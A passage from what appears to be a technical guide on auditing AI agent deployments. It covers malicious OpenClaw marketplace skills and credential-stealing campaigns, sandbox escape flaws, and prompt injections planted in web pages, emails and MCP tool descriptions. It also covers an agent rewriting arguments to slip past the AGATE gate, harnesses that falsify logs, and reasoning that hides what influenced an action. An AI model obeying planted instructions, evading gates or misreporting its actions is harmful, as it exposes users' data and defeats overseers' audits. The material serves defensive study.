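| High | 5.2% | Hidden instructions, disguised code or collection of passwords and keys |
| Medium | 8.1% | Data sent to an outside address, or use of administrator rights |
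| Low | 12.8% | Unneeded permissions or unpinned dependencies |

A skill with an unpinned dependency installs whichever version of that package is available, so anyone who takes over the package can change what the skill does. Developers usually leave dependencies unpinned through carelessness.

The researchers describe the high-severity group as likely malicious, but they assigned severity to patterns in advance without judging each author's intent. Their manual review of the 87 riskiest skills found clear signs of malice in only 23. Security-testing skills are a particular problem for this method because a tool that checks for exposed passwords has to search for them. SkillScan flagged 67.4% of these skills, but about two-thirds of the 60 flagged ones reviewed by hand looked legitimate. The 5.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many skills are malware.

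*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with the same lead researcher, tested behaviour instead. The researchers started with 98,380 skills from the same marketplaces and ran the 4,287 most suspicious in isolated containers, with fake passwords and keys as bait. They confirmed 157 as malicious, 0.16% of the initial set. This is a minimum, because each test had a 60-second limit. In a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates, 93.2% contained triggers that the test never set off.

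One attacker, who imitated well-known brands, produced 54.1% of the confirmed malicious skills. The number of malicious skills can therefore rise sharply without many more attackers.

A carelessly written skill can leak the boiler firm's records as easily as a malicious one, so the author's intent makes no difference to what belongs in the trusted base. Intent does matter when choosing a remedy, because a careless author may fix a reported flaw, while a malicious one will look for a better way to hide it.

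### The attacks on OpenClaw's marketplace

MITRE investigated four OpenClaw cases dated between 25 January and 3 February 2026. In the first, a researcher found hundreds of control panels exposed to the internet and used the chat interface to gain full control inside a container. In another, a single click on a malicious link let a web page change OpenClaw's configuration, turn off confirmation requests and run commands on the host. In the fourth, an attacker used an instruction planted on a web page to run a script that added their own instructions to future system prompts.

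The remaining case was a demonstration with a poisoned skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. A hidden prompt in the skill let its publishers run any code on the user's computer. They also exploited weaknesses in a programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. Popularity is a weak reason to trust a skill. Liu, Wang and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 35.2% of skills from code repositories with more than 100 stars, compared with 46.1% of skills from less popular ones. The rate did not differ significantly between recently updated skills and others.

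Criminals were using ClawHub too. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. It attributes 335 of them to a single campaign, which it calls ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw bot narrates Koi's report, *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated the findings.

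The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking documentation that told users to install something else first. On a Mac, the instructions led to a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Seventeen of the skills claimed to connect an agent to Google Workspace, so a small firm that wanted help with email and calendars could easily have chosen one. A monitor on the agent's tool calls wouldn't have helped if an employee, rather than the agent, had pasted the command into a terminal.

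The other six malicious skills worked differently. One posed as a weather tool and sent the contents of the agent's configuration file, which can contain credentials, to an outside address. Two others had a command hidden about 180 lines into a working search program. The command gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone used the search.

By 16 February ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count had risen to 824, or about 8%. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17% from the first few weeks. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports that the security company Snyk found a different kind of problem, critical flaws that exposed credentials, in 283 of 3,984 skills.

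All these companies sell security products, and they counted different things at different times. Even so, Koi's figures are so far above 0.16% that definitions alone may not explain the gap. Liu, Chen and colleagues studied marketplaces that list skills from public code repositories, whereas one campaign had flooded ClawHub. An auditor shouldn't assume that a rate measured on one marketplace applies to another.

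### Sandbox flaws, versions and settings

If the boiler firm installed no skills, it would still depend on the harness and any sandbox it used. OpenClaw can run commands inside a Docker container, which has its own files and limited access to the host. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24763* (2026), the public record of a flaw in this feature, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. OpenClaw did not safely handle PATH, a setting that lists where a computer looks for programs. A logged-in user who could change such settings could influence which commands ran in the container.

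According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-mc68-q9jw-2h3v* (2026), the flaw affected installations with Docker sandboxing on, and version 2026.1.29 fixed it. The advisory describes harm inside the container, including exposure of sensitive data, but not a direct escape to the host. An operator who left the sandbox off avoided this flaw but had much less protection overall.

A second advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-w235-x559-36mg* (2026), does describe an escape. If an attacker could influence the sandbox's settings, or an operator pasted in settings from an untrusted source, the container could gain access to sensitive host folders or control of the whole machine. The flaw affected every version up to 2026.2.14, including 2026.1.29, which had fixed the first flaw. An auditor who recommended 2026.1.29 on 2 February would have had to change that advice by 18 February, when the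 second advisory appeared.

Li and colleagues tested Agent-BOM on version 2026.2.6, which came between the two fixes, so their assumption that the sandbox was secure depended on its settings as well as its code.

The agent's command checks can fail too. GitLab's *GHSA-mhq8-78pj-5j79* (July 2026) described a flaw in the list of commands that OpenClaw could approve automatically on some paired devices. OpenClaw checked a command before the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, had expanded it. A harmless-looking argument could then become the name of a file for the command to use, so the command that ran could differ from the one OpenClaw had approved.

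A threat model that trusts "OpenClaw's sandbox" or "the agent's kernel" is therefore too vague to audit. It should specify the version, whether the sandbox is on, which host folders the container can reach and how the container connects to the network. The auditor should read these details from the running system, because an installation guide shows only the intended setup, and should check them again after an update or a change of settings.

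### AGATE's hidden dependence on the harness

Another approach is to trust as little of the harness as possible. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate that checks, before a tool call runs, whether someone with authority permitted the call and whether the data in it may go to that destination. The gate decides using ordinary code, without a language model.

Permission can come from rules the operator sets or from an approval the harness reports. Each approval covers one exact set of arguments in one session and, by default, expires after 30 minutes or three uses. To track data, AGATE keeps fingerprints of text the agent has read and looks for matches in outgoing calls.

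AGATE's trusted base includes its own decision code, the adapters that connect it to each harness, the operator's rules and its stored records. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it also depends on three functions of the host:

- Call interception: the harness has to give AGATE each call before running it. A call that takes another route never reaches the gate.
- Approval events: if the harness reports that the office manager approved a refund, she must really have approved it. A false report would create a valid permission.
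- Access controls: the agent and its skills must not be able to edit AGATE's rules or records.

These dependencies remain even when the list of trusted components omits the rest of the harness. For example, a malicious skill with the agent's full privileges might rewrite the rules without making a tool call for AGATE to check.

The tests show that much depends on whether AGATE can block calls. It could do so on a system called DeepSeek Harness, but on OpenCode the connection used in the tests could only record them. Across 12 business scenarios, calls to the expected tool and recipient occurred in all 12 on OpenCode and in two on DeepSeek Harness. The whole difference can't be attributed to blocking, because the systems also differed in other ways and some of the calls may have been legitimate. One of the two on DeepSeek Harness was an ordinary message to its intended recipient.

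The other was a real bypass. AGATE blocked a call because its data matched text from a source the policy restricted. The model then rewrote the arguments, and AGATE allowed a later call to delete emails permanently. The deletion tool was a dummy, so no real emails were deleted.

The outcome also depended on the operator's rules. In one scenario, a memory file contained a false claim that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. The operator had permitted no tools in advance and AGATE had no genuine approval on record, so it blocked the refund. If the operator had broadly allowed the refund tool, the refund would have passed the authorisation check, leaving only the data check.

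The data check also interfered with normal work. In six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, AGATE refused at least one call. Five of the eight refusals involved legitimate reuse of text, and two were false matches on file names. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result, or how much delay AGATE adds to a live call.

They also tried to test whether an agent could tamper with AGATE's own files, but the test used a default location instead of the real one. Access to the actual files remains untested, so an operator would have to check those permissions separately.

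### Matching the remedy to the failure

Signing, review, isolation and tighter permissions protect against different problems.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Someone alters a skill or impersonates its publisher | The real publisher releases malicious or careless code |
| Review before installation | The skill contains known malware or visible flaws | The skill hides its purpose or downloads harmful code later |
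| Isolation | The skill's code tries to reach the rest of the machine | The sandbox has a flaw, or a person runs the code outside it |
| Fewer permissions | The skill uses access that its job doesn't require | The skill misuses access that its job does require |

A digital signature shows who published a skill and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show whether the skill is safe, just as attestation can't show that a genuine agent will behave well. The ClawHavoc attackers could have signed every skill with their own key. Signing would still help a marketplace remove everything published under the same key, which is useful when one attacker produces more than half of the confirmed malware.

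Review can catch some of these skills before anyone installs them. OpenClaw sends each skill published on ClawHub to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service that checks for known malware and uses a language model to analyse the skill's instructions and code. ClawHub approves skills with a benign result, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. Daily re-scans check for later changes.

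OpenClaw warns that "A clean scan doesn’t mean a skill is safe", partly because a scan may miss harmful instructions written in ordinary language. This is a serious gap, since 84.2% of the flaws that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in confirmed malicious skills were in the main instruction file, and only 8.5% were in executable code. A reviewer also can't inspect code that a server will supply later.

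Isolation limits the damage a skill can do when a review misses something. Unit 42 found that OpenClaw did not separate a skill's logic from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill could act through accounts the agent was already logged in to. If the boiler firm ran a calendar skill in its own container, without access to the customer database or the assistant's credentials, a hidden command in the skill's code could do much less damage. The firm would still need to check the skill's written instructions, because the assistant might follow them outside the container.

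Restricting permissions protects against both careless and malicious skills, but a skill can still abuse the access it needs. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a skill that sent financial queries through an attacker's server, exposing users' portfolio identifiers and session tokens. The skill needed network access to do its job, so its permissions wouldn't have revealed the problem, and the firm would have had to find out who ran the server.

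Booking visits is simple enough that the boiler firm could write its own page of instructions, without scripts, instead of using the marketplace. That would remove an outside publisher from its trusted base. The firm would still rely on OpenClaw and the calendar company, so someone there would need to install updates and check the sandbox settings afterwards.

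## Can the audit record be trusted?

The boiler firm could protect itself from now on by writing its own booking instructions, but an auditor investigating the leak of Mrs Adeyemi's address also has to establish what happened earlier. If the assistant had used a marketplace skill since March, the evidence against that skill would be in the assistant's logs, which the skill might have been able to change.

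An audit needs a record with four properties:

- complete: every relevant event has an entry;
- unaltered: nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them;
- correctly attributed: each entry identifies who or what acted, and on whose authority;
- informative: an auditor can work out why the agent acted.

A record can have some of these properties without the others. If the assistant sent four emails but logged only three, the log can be genuine and unaltered but still incomplete.

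### A collector that runs beside the agent

Li and colleagues assume that attackers can't tamper with Agent-BOM's telemetry, but they collected it with a plugin inside OpenClaw, where third-party skills ran with the agent's full privileges. Unless the operator separates the plugin from the skills, a malicious skill may be able to stop the plugin, edit its files or feed it false events. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists telemetry tampering among the attacks that operators should expect.

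The assumption is reasonable in a study of whether a graph can represent an attack. But a firm that uses the method has to make it true, for example by running the collector under a separate account and sending each entry immediately to storage where the agent can't change or delete it.

Records also go missing without an attacker. In tests for *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), two programs writing to the same ledger at once silently lost 9.66% of the records, and eight programs lost 31.32%. The boiler firm could have this problem if its assistant and its parts agent shared a log file.

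In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found another kind of gap in the records of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that accepts one tool call at a time. When the model requested several calls at once, the harness rejected the request, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the original request nor the rejection. This and one other kind of rejection left gaps in 19 of 28 runs. The rejected calls never ran, but an auditor may need to know what the model attempted.

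Dai and colleagues also used a language model to review 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. The model quoted lines of source code in its review, and a model from another company gave the same verdict on 15 of the 16 frameworks.

### What a hash chain can prove

A common way to protect a log is to chain its entries together with hashes, the short fingerprints used in attestation. In the version that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, each hash covers an entry and the previous hash, and the first entry uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. Suppose the boiler firm's log has three entries:

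1. The assistant read an email from a stranger.
2. It looked up Mrs Adeyemi's record.
3. It sent a reply to the stranger.

The software computes

h₁ = H(entry 1 ‖ GENESIS)

h₂ = H(entry 2 ‖ h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3 ‖ h₂)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. If someone later changes entry 2 to show a lookup of the stranger's own record, the entry no longer matches h₂. If they replace h₂ as well, h₃ no longer matches.

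Someone who can edit the whole file can recompute both hashes, and the forged chain will then pass the check. They could also delete entry 3, which leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The firm can detect either change only if it keeps a copy of h₃ somewhere the intruder can't reach. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including a trusted timestamp, a store that accepts each entry only once, and publication in a public log. How often the firm saves a hash also matters, because if it sends the latest one to its accountant every night, an intruder at noon can still rewrite that morning's entries undetected.

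A secret key makes forgery harder. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that checking a keyed chain caught all 500 edits in a test of five kinds of edit, such as removing a middle entry or swapping two entries. The attacker in this test didn't know the key, but a malicious skill might find it if the collector stored it among the agent's files.

A hash chain cannot reveal that the software left out an entry or wrote a false one. If the harness had left out the lookup, the log would have two entries and a valid chain, and the accountant's copy of the latest hash would match it. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by altering a coding agent's harness. The altered harness left the model's reply out of the record in 14 runs and added a sentence that the model had never written in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

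*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves a general version of this limit. Two histories can leave identical records even if, in one of them, the agent also sent a forbidden email that it didn't log. An auditor who has only those records can't tell the histories apart, so no sound rule can clear the agent. One authenticated forbidden email disproves the claim that the agent never sent any, but to support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that no email is missing from the records.

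### Three places to collect evidence

That evidence has to come from a record the agent doesn't write. The firm could collect it in the harness, in the operating system, or at the network edge, where traffic leaves for the model provider and the outside world.

| Place | What a collector there can record | What it misses | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The assembled context, memory, tool arguments and approvals | Anything the harness omits, and actions by code that bypasses it | The harness and all code with the same permissions |
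| Operating system | Programs started and files changed | Which email or note led to the action | The operating system's kernel and whoever administers the machine |
| Network edge | Requests to the model, its replies and outgoing mail | Actions that stay on the machine | Whoever runs the collector, and the controls that stop traffic going around it |

The Postmark incident shows why the firm might want more than one log. The harness would have logged only a permitted email, while a mail gateway run by the firm would also have logged the hidden recipient. But the gateway's log wouldn't have shown why the assistant sent the email. The auditor would have to work that out from the harness's record of the context.

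Dai and colleagues tested such a combination on coding agents. A proxy outside the harness logged all traffic with the model, and a second logger recorded programs and file changes. Scripts then compared these logs with the harness's own record to find events the harness had left out and entries that had no match in the logs. The comparison exposed all 28 falsified records that had passed the hash check.

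In a stricter test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before creating the records. The scripts found 64 of 66 planted alterations, and the check for added or changed entries flagged none of 84 untouched records. The check for missing entries flagged 15 untouched records. Those flags were correct because SWE-agent had dropped some of the model's requests.

The rules need adjusting for each harness, though. On an earlier set of records, with only the exceptions the researchers had planned in advance, the check for added or changed entries wrongly flagged 37 of 115 untouched records. Most of these false alarms occurred because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so the proxy had no copy to match. After the researchers added more exceptions, one false alarm remained.

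The operating-system log was useful when the false information reached the model too. The researchers changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the harness's record, so the proxy's log contained the same false result. The operating-system log held the test program's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

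Careful reading of the harness's record was much less effective. The most cautious of three language models correctly flagged 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, correctly flagged 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones.

The detection rates come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they may not hold for an office assistant that runs for months. The method also assumes that whoever keeps the ledger is honest. An auditor can check part of the ledger against the model provider's records, and in this study all 708 model calls matched exactly. The boiler firm could ask its provider how long it keeps these records. The firm would need protected hardware to secure a collector against the machine's owner.

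### Whose email was it?

A complete set of entries can still leave the sender uncertain. In an example constructed by Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao and colleagues call the verdict "undecidable" until another record, such as the identity of the program that connected to the gateway, shows who sent the fourth email.

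The boiler firm can easily avoid this problem by giving the assistant its own mail account, separate from the office manager's. If the parts agent also used that account, the auditor would still have to tell the two agents apart. Sharma and Shah (2026) point out in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* that a trace may contain every call without showing which ones an agent made under a particular delegation. When the assistant asks the parts agent to order a valve, each resulting call should therefore carry an identifier for that request.

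Approvals need the same care. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's chat interface logged that a user had confirmed an email. The firm's policy required a grant (a recorded permission naming the recipient and the attachment) from a separate server, but that server had none. The confirmation is evidence that something happened in the interface under the user's account, but it doesn't show that the user approved that recipient and attachment or understood what they were approving.

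### One deletion with two possible reasons

Suppose the office manager asks the assistant one morning to clear out old files. At noon, a stranger's email arrives that describes deleting the folder of current quotations as routine maintenance. The assistant then deletes the folder. The action log has one accurate entry for the deletion, but it doesn't show which message caused it.

To choose between the explanations, the auditor needs to know what was in the model's context and where each part came from. Finding the folder's name only in the stranger's email is good evidence that the email influenced the deletion. If the office manager also named the folder, the auditor needs to check other details, such as whether the deletion began before the email arrived.

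*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording these origins whenever data moves between parts of the system. Each entry would include the data's source and a hash of its content, and entries for actions would also include the origin of the arguments and any approval. The paper cites a measurement of hash-chained action logs in which each event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. At that size, a run with 1,000 events would need only about half a megabyte, although storing the hashed text itself would take more.

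The auditor could also rerun the task in an isolated copy of the system, with and without the stranger's email. If the assistant deleted the folder in 18 of 20 runs with the email and one of 20 without it, the email would be the likely cause. A single rerun would be weak evidence because the model's output varies. The provider may have replaced the model since the original run, so the firm should record the exact version it used.

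### Does written reasoning reflect what drove the action?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. An auditor might hope this text explains the deletion, and researchers often treat it as an explanation too. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) sampled 1,000 papers that used written reasoning and found that 244 did so.

To test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer, researchers usually add a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

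Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs. Among the 10,276 answers that a hint had changed, the share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. These figures depend on how researchers classify the reasoning. In earlier work on the same cases, Young found that three classification methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

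In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning text but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a firm that saves only the assistant's replies would lose much of this evidence. A reply can also look normal after a harmful action. In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an attack counted as successful only if the reply looked normal.

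Young's hints were part of the question, but most material that reaches the boiler firm's assistant comes from emails and tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models identically worded information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. When an answer followed the preference, they checked whether the model's reasoning recorded the decision to follow it.

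All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed a related gap for seven models but widened it for four. The tests used preferences rather than planted instructions, and measured answers rather than actions such as deleting files. The result still matters to auditors because text written by strangers usually reaches an agent through tools, where the models' reasoning was less informative.

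The reasoning may also come after the decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) checks whether models' internal signals show a decision to use a tool before the visible reasoning begins. If they do, the reasoning may justify the decision rather than produce it.

### Incomplete reasoning can still help

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be accurate in what it includes, because a short text can't describe everything that influenced a model's output. They tested three small models and found that many explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests, such as whether removing the reasoning changed the answer.

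They also generated repeated explanations for the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was nearly 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. So incompleteness explains some of the omissions, but probably not all. The distinction also helps an auditor less than it helps a researcher, because the auditor usually has only one explanation, from the original run. If that explanation leaves out the stranger's email, the auditor still has to find the email some other way.

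METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that a model's reasoning may contain enough information for developers to monitor it, even if the reasoning doesn't describe every influence on the model. METR compares the reasoning to a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning. The Hugging Face investigation fits this finding, because the agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

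How much reasoning helps in detecting tailored answers depends on where the preference came from and which model reads the reasoning. Gema and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to identify answers tailored to a user's preferences. They measured the probability that it scored a randomly chosen tailored answer above an untailored one, where guessing would give 0.5. With the reasoning included, the result was 0.71–0.73. Including the reasoning accounted for 0.01–0.02 of that when the preference came from the user, and brought no detectable improvement when it came from a tool. The weaker GPT-4o-mini improved slightly with the reasoning in both cases.

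For the deleted folder, the auditor should use the reasoning to decide what to check next. If the reasoning mentions a maintenance instruction, the auditor can look for that instruction in the context and find out who wrote it. If it mentions only the office manager's request, the auditor should still check the email. An audit also shouldn't start only when the reasoning looks suspicious. Agent-BOM's rule for privilege abuse begins with a reasoning step, so it could miss cases where the model acted on a false claim of authority without writing the claim down. Starting from sensitive actions as well would reduce that risk.

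An auditor also has to avoid counting the agent's own words as independent support. Dai and colleagues asked three models to label the evidence they cited, and all three made this mistake. The share of citations the models labeled as corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the sources justified.

### Measuring missed attacks and false alarms

Zhao and colleagues propose testing an audit method on runs with known violations. They would keep a complete reference copy of each record and give the auditors damaged versions, such as ones with missing fields or entries or a log that has been shortened and re-signed. A good method should reach the right verdict when the evidence is sufficient and return "undecidable" when it isn't.

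For the boiler firm's problem, researchers could create pairs of runs that end in the same deletion. In one, the office manager requests it. In the other, planted text induces it, and a rerun without that text confirms the cause. Auditors who had no part in designing the method would each see only one run from a pair, and would fix their rules before seeing any. The results would give two error rates:

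missed attacks = induced deletions that the auditor clears ÷ all induced deletions

false alarms = requested deletions that the auditor flags ÷ all requested deletions

The researchers should report undecidable cases separately, since an auditor could otherwise avoid both kinds of error by never reaching a verdict. To find out whether written reasoning helps, they could remove it from half the records and compare the error rates. They could test the operating-system and network logs the same way.

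Threat models should include some attackers who know the auditors' rules. Dai and colleagues gave a model their comparison rules and asked it to add false entries that would escape detection. It made 100 attempts in two rounds of 50. Against the original rules, all 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. A stricter rule, finished after the first round, stopped all 50 second-round attempts but raised two false alarms on 21 clean records from one harness.

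The test also has to be large enough. If a method makes no errors in *n* independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For the four Agent-BOM scenarios, that limit is about 53%, even if we treat them as a random sample of attacks. For the 84 untouched records that Dai and colleagues' check passed, it is about 3.5%. If the boiler firm's assistant handled 200 emails a week, a false-alarm rate of 3.5% would lead to seven unnecessary investigations a week. If a test used 300 pairs of deletions and found no errors, the limit would fall to about 1% for each kind of error.

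## Writing an audit scope and its exclusions

The boiler firm could learn nothing about leaked addresses or false supplier details from a 1% error rate for deleted folders. The firm and its auditor need to agree on a written scope before testing starts.

### Five steps

1. List the assets and the effects that would matter. One asset can suffer in several ways. For example, an outsider could read the firm's calendar, fill it with false visits or delete the real ones.
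2. List the channels into the agent and who can write to each. The eight channels described earlier are a starting point, but the auditor should check the running system, because a calendar that accepts invitations from anyone has more possible writers than one that doesn't.
3. Name each trusted component and the evidence for trusting it.
4. Define what counts as a finding.
5. Name each exclusion and who covers it.

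For the third step, *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) offers an inventory template. It starts with the agent's owner and purpose, then covers the model, prompts, tools, memory, approvals, logs and links to other agents. The firm would record each tool's source, permissions and side effects.

An inventory lists what the firm relies on but doesn't justify that reliance. Chu proposes identifying a model by a hash of its weights or, if the provider keeps the weights private, by a certificate that ties the model's name to a particular version of the service. Both are evidence only of the model's identity. Chu makes the date of the last security review optional, but the firm should record it because evidence goes out of date. For example, the advice to install OpenClaw version 2026.1.29 lasted only 16 days.

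The auditor should also write down what would happen if each trusted component failed. *RuralShield* (2026) describes a security system for healthcare organisations with limited resources. It notes that an attacker who took over one of the programs that carry out approved actions could go beyond the approved workflow. The boiler firm's entry for its mail gateway might read, "If this fails, email can leave without a record."

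For the fourth step, *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) defines findings that a program can check. A run violates confidentiality if sensitive content from a protected source appears at a destination the attacker controls. A separate check covers unauthorised actions. To test confidentiality, the boiler firm could invent a customer and search outgoing mail for her details.

A looser definition would produce findings for almost any agent. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) reports that every agent with tool access has critical findings, because a path exists from the user's input to the tools. The boiler firm's assistant needs such a path to do its job, so the path alone shouldn't count as a finding.

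The definition also has to cover failed attempts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not count a prohibited action as a violation if the system blocks it before it runs. That is reasonable for a claim about the whole system, but the auditor should record blocked attempts separately to show how much the firm depends on the monitor.

### What the threat frameworks contribute

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published on 9 December 2025, is useful for finding omissions. OWASP (2025) calls it a "clear starting point". It covers ten kinds of risk:

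- hijacked goals;
- misuse of tools;
- abuse of identity and privilege;
- supply-chain vulnerabilities;
- unexpected code execution;
- poisoned memory and context;
- insecure communication between agents;
- cascading failures;
- exploitation of people's trust in agents;
- rogue agents.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) connects most of the risks it lists to real incidents. An auditor can go through the list and explain why each risk is in or out of scope.

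MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes in more detail how attacks work. It groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve, such as gaining or keeping access. For OpenClaw, MITRE also recorded whether each technique had only been demonstrated or had been used in practice, and suggested mitigations. In February 2026 it was still investigating mitigations for three techniques, including escape to the host machine.

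An auditor can turn these entries into tests. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web text, user commands and output from skills in the same way, without trust levels or expiry dates. At the boiler firm, the auditor could therefore check whether the assistant's saved notes are labelled to distinguish the office manager's from a stranger's.

MAESTRO, a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the foundation model to the wider ecosystem. This helps an auditor follow an attack from one part to another. Leath and Huang used it in TITO, their tool for scanning source code. In a sample agent with five tools, TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. One attack path led from a user's message through the model to shell commands and database queries.

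TITO covers only the first three layers, because source code contains less information about deployment, monitoring, compliance and outside services. A clean scan therefore leaves much of the system unexamined. Leath and Huang recommend scanning every code change and showing developers only the threats that the change introduces or alters. A written scope also needs updating as the code changes, because a new tool can add both a channel and an effect.

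None of these frameworks settles which components to trust. For example, OWASP's entry on rogue agents covers misalignment and self-directed action. Li and colleagues tested that entry with an agent whose malicious system prompt told it to mislead another agent. That test fits their assumption that the model service is sound. An auditor who treats the model as untrusted would also have to consider whether the model acts harmfully without such a prompt. An auditor who shares their assumption and one who doesn't could therefore both mark the entry as covered after doing different work.

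The same component can also defend against one threat and open a route for another. The Cloud Security Alliance's analysis of OpenClaw lists session compaction, which summarises old conversation, as a mitigation for slow manipulation over many messages. But Dash and colleagues identified such summaries as a way to plant false memories. The auditor has to decide whether to rely on the summariser, and can't do so from either threat's place on a list.

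### A healthcare workflow with one attacker left untested

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested an application that writes medical reports, including reports on possible Covid-19 cases. The patient records were synthetic. The threat model lists four assets: patient records, the integrity of the report, hidden context such as system prompts, and a library of reference X-rays.

Kearns tested three attackers:

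- a logged-in user who changes a request on its way to the server;
- someone who plants text in clinical notes;
- someone who plants text in the X-ray library, which the agent searches for similar cases.

None of them can access the model's weights, the provider's infrastructure or the application server.

Dehghantanha and Kearns both map their threats to OWASP's lists, but they trust different components, as their choice of a third attacker also shows. Dehghantanha includes an organisation's own document store and the software that indexes it in the trusted computing base (TCB), while Kearns treats the application's own X-ray library as a possible source of attack.

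In the original design, one agent could use every tool, and the application built its prompts from data the user's computer could change. The redesign builds prompts on the server and divides the work among four agents, each with limited data and a list of permitted tools. It also screens report requests for text that resembles an injection and checks for unauthorised tool calls before passing on an agent's output.

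Kearns ran 20 scenarios for each attacker on five small, low-cost models. The last two rows of the table regroup the attacks made through clinical notes and the X-ray library by their aim.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Changed request | 59% | Not run |
| Text in clinical notes | 42% | 25% |
| Text in the X-ray library | 31% | 10% |
| Aim: change the Covid-19 result | 58.8% | 40.0% |
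| Aim: anything outside the report task | 21.7% | 2.5% |

Kearns didn't run the changed requests against the redesign because data from the user's computer no longer entered its prompts that way.

Of the 35 attacks that still worked, 32 altered the Covid-19 result or its stated probability. An agent that writes the report doesn't need extra records or tools to write a different result, so restricting its access couldn't stop this. When the planted text was in the clinical notes, the success rate for these attacks fell only from 76.7% to 73.3%.

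The list of assets therefore greatly affected the conclusion. If Kearns had left out the integrity of the report and counted only attacks with other aims, the redesign would have failed in just three of 120 trials. An auditor using OpenClaw's rule would also have closed most reports of altered results, because the attacks didn't have to bypass a policy, login or sandbox.

The results are limited because Kearns scored the attacks alone, ran each scenario once per model and didn't test attackers who adapted to the finished defences. The grouping by aim also came after the results were known. The results don't show which controls helped most. The screening accounts for at most six of the 43 attacks that worked before the redesign but not after it, and the lists of permitted tools account for another six.

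#### The malicious MCP server

The threat model also names a fourth attacker, the operator of a malicious or compromised MCP server, but Kearns did not test it. In the redesign, the report-writing agent receives patient information and uses an external MCP server for its report templates.

The redesign would block any new tool the server added, because the tool wouldn't be on the agent's list, but it wouldn't detect a change in a permitted tool's description or behaviour. A hostile server could therefore add an instruction to the template tool's description telling the agent to report a different Covid-19 result. The screening wouldn't catch this, because it examines only the report request. If the agent sends the report's contents to the server to fill in the template, the server could also copy them.

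No attack in the tests disclosed a patient record under the redesign. That result applies to attackers who write to clinical notes or the X-ray library, but it is not evidence about hostile servers. An attacker might gain control of a server without the operator's cooperation. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes attackers who compromise software that a legitimate server depends on or claim the name of an abandoned package.

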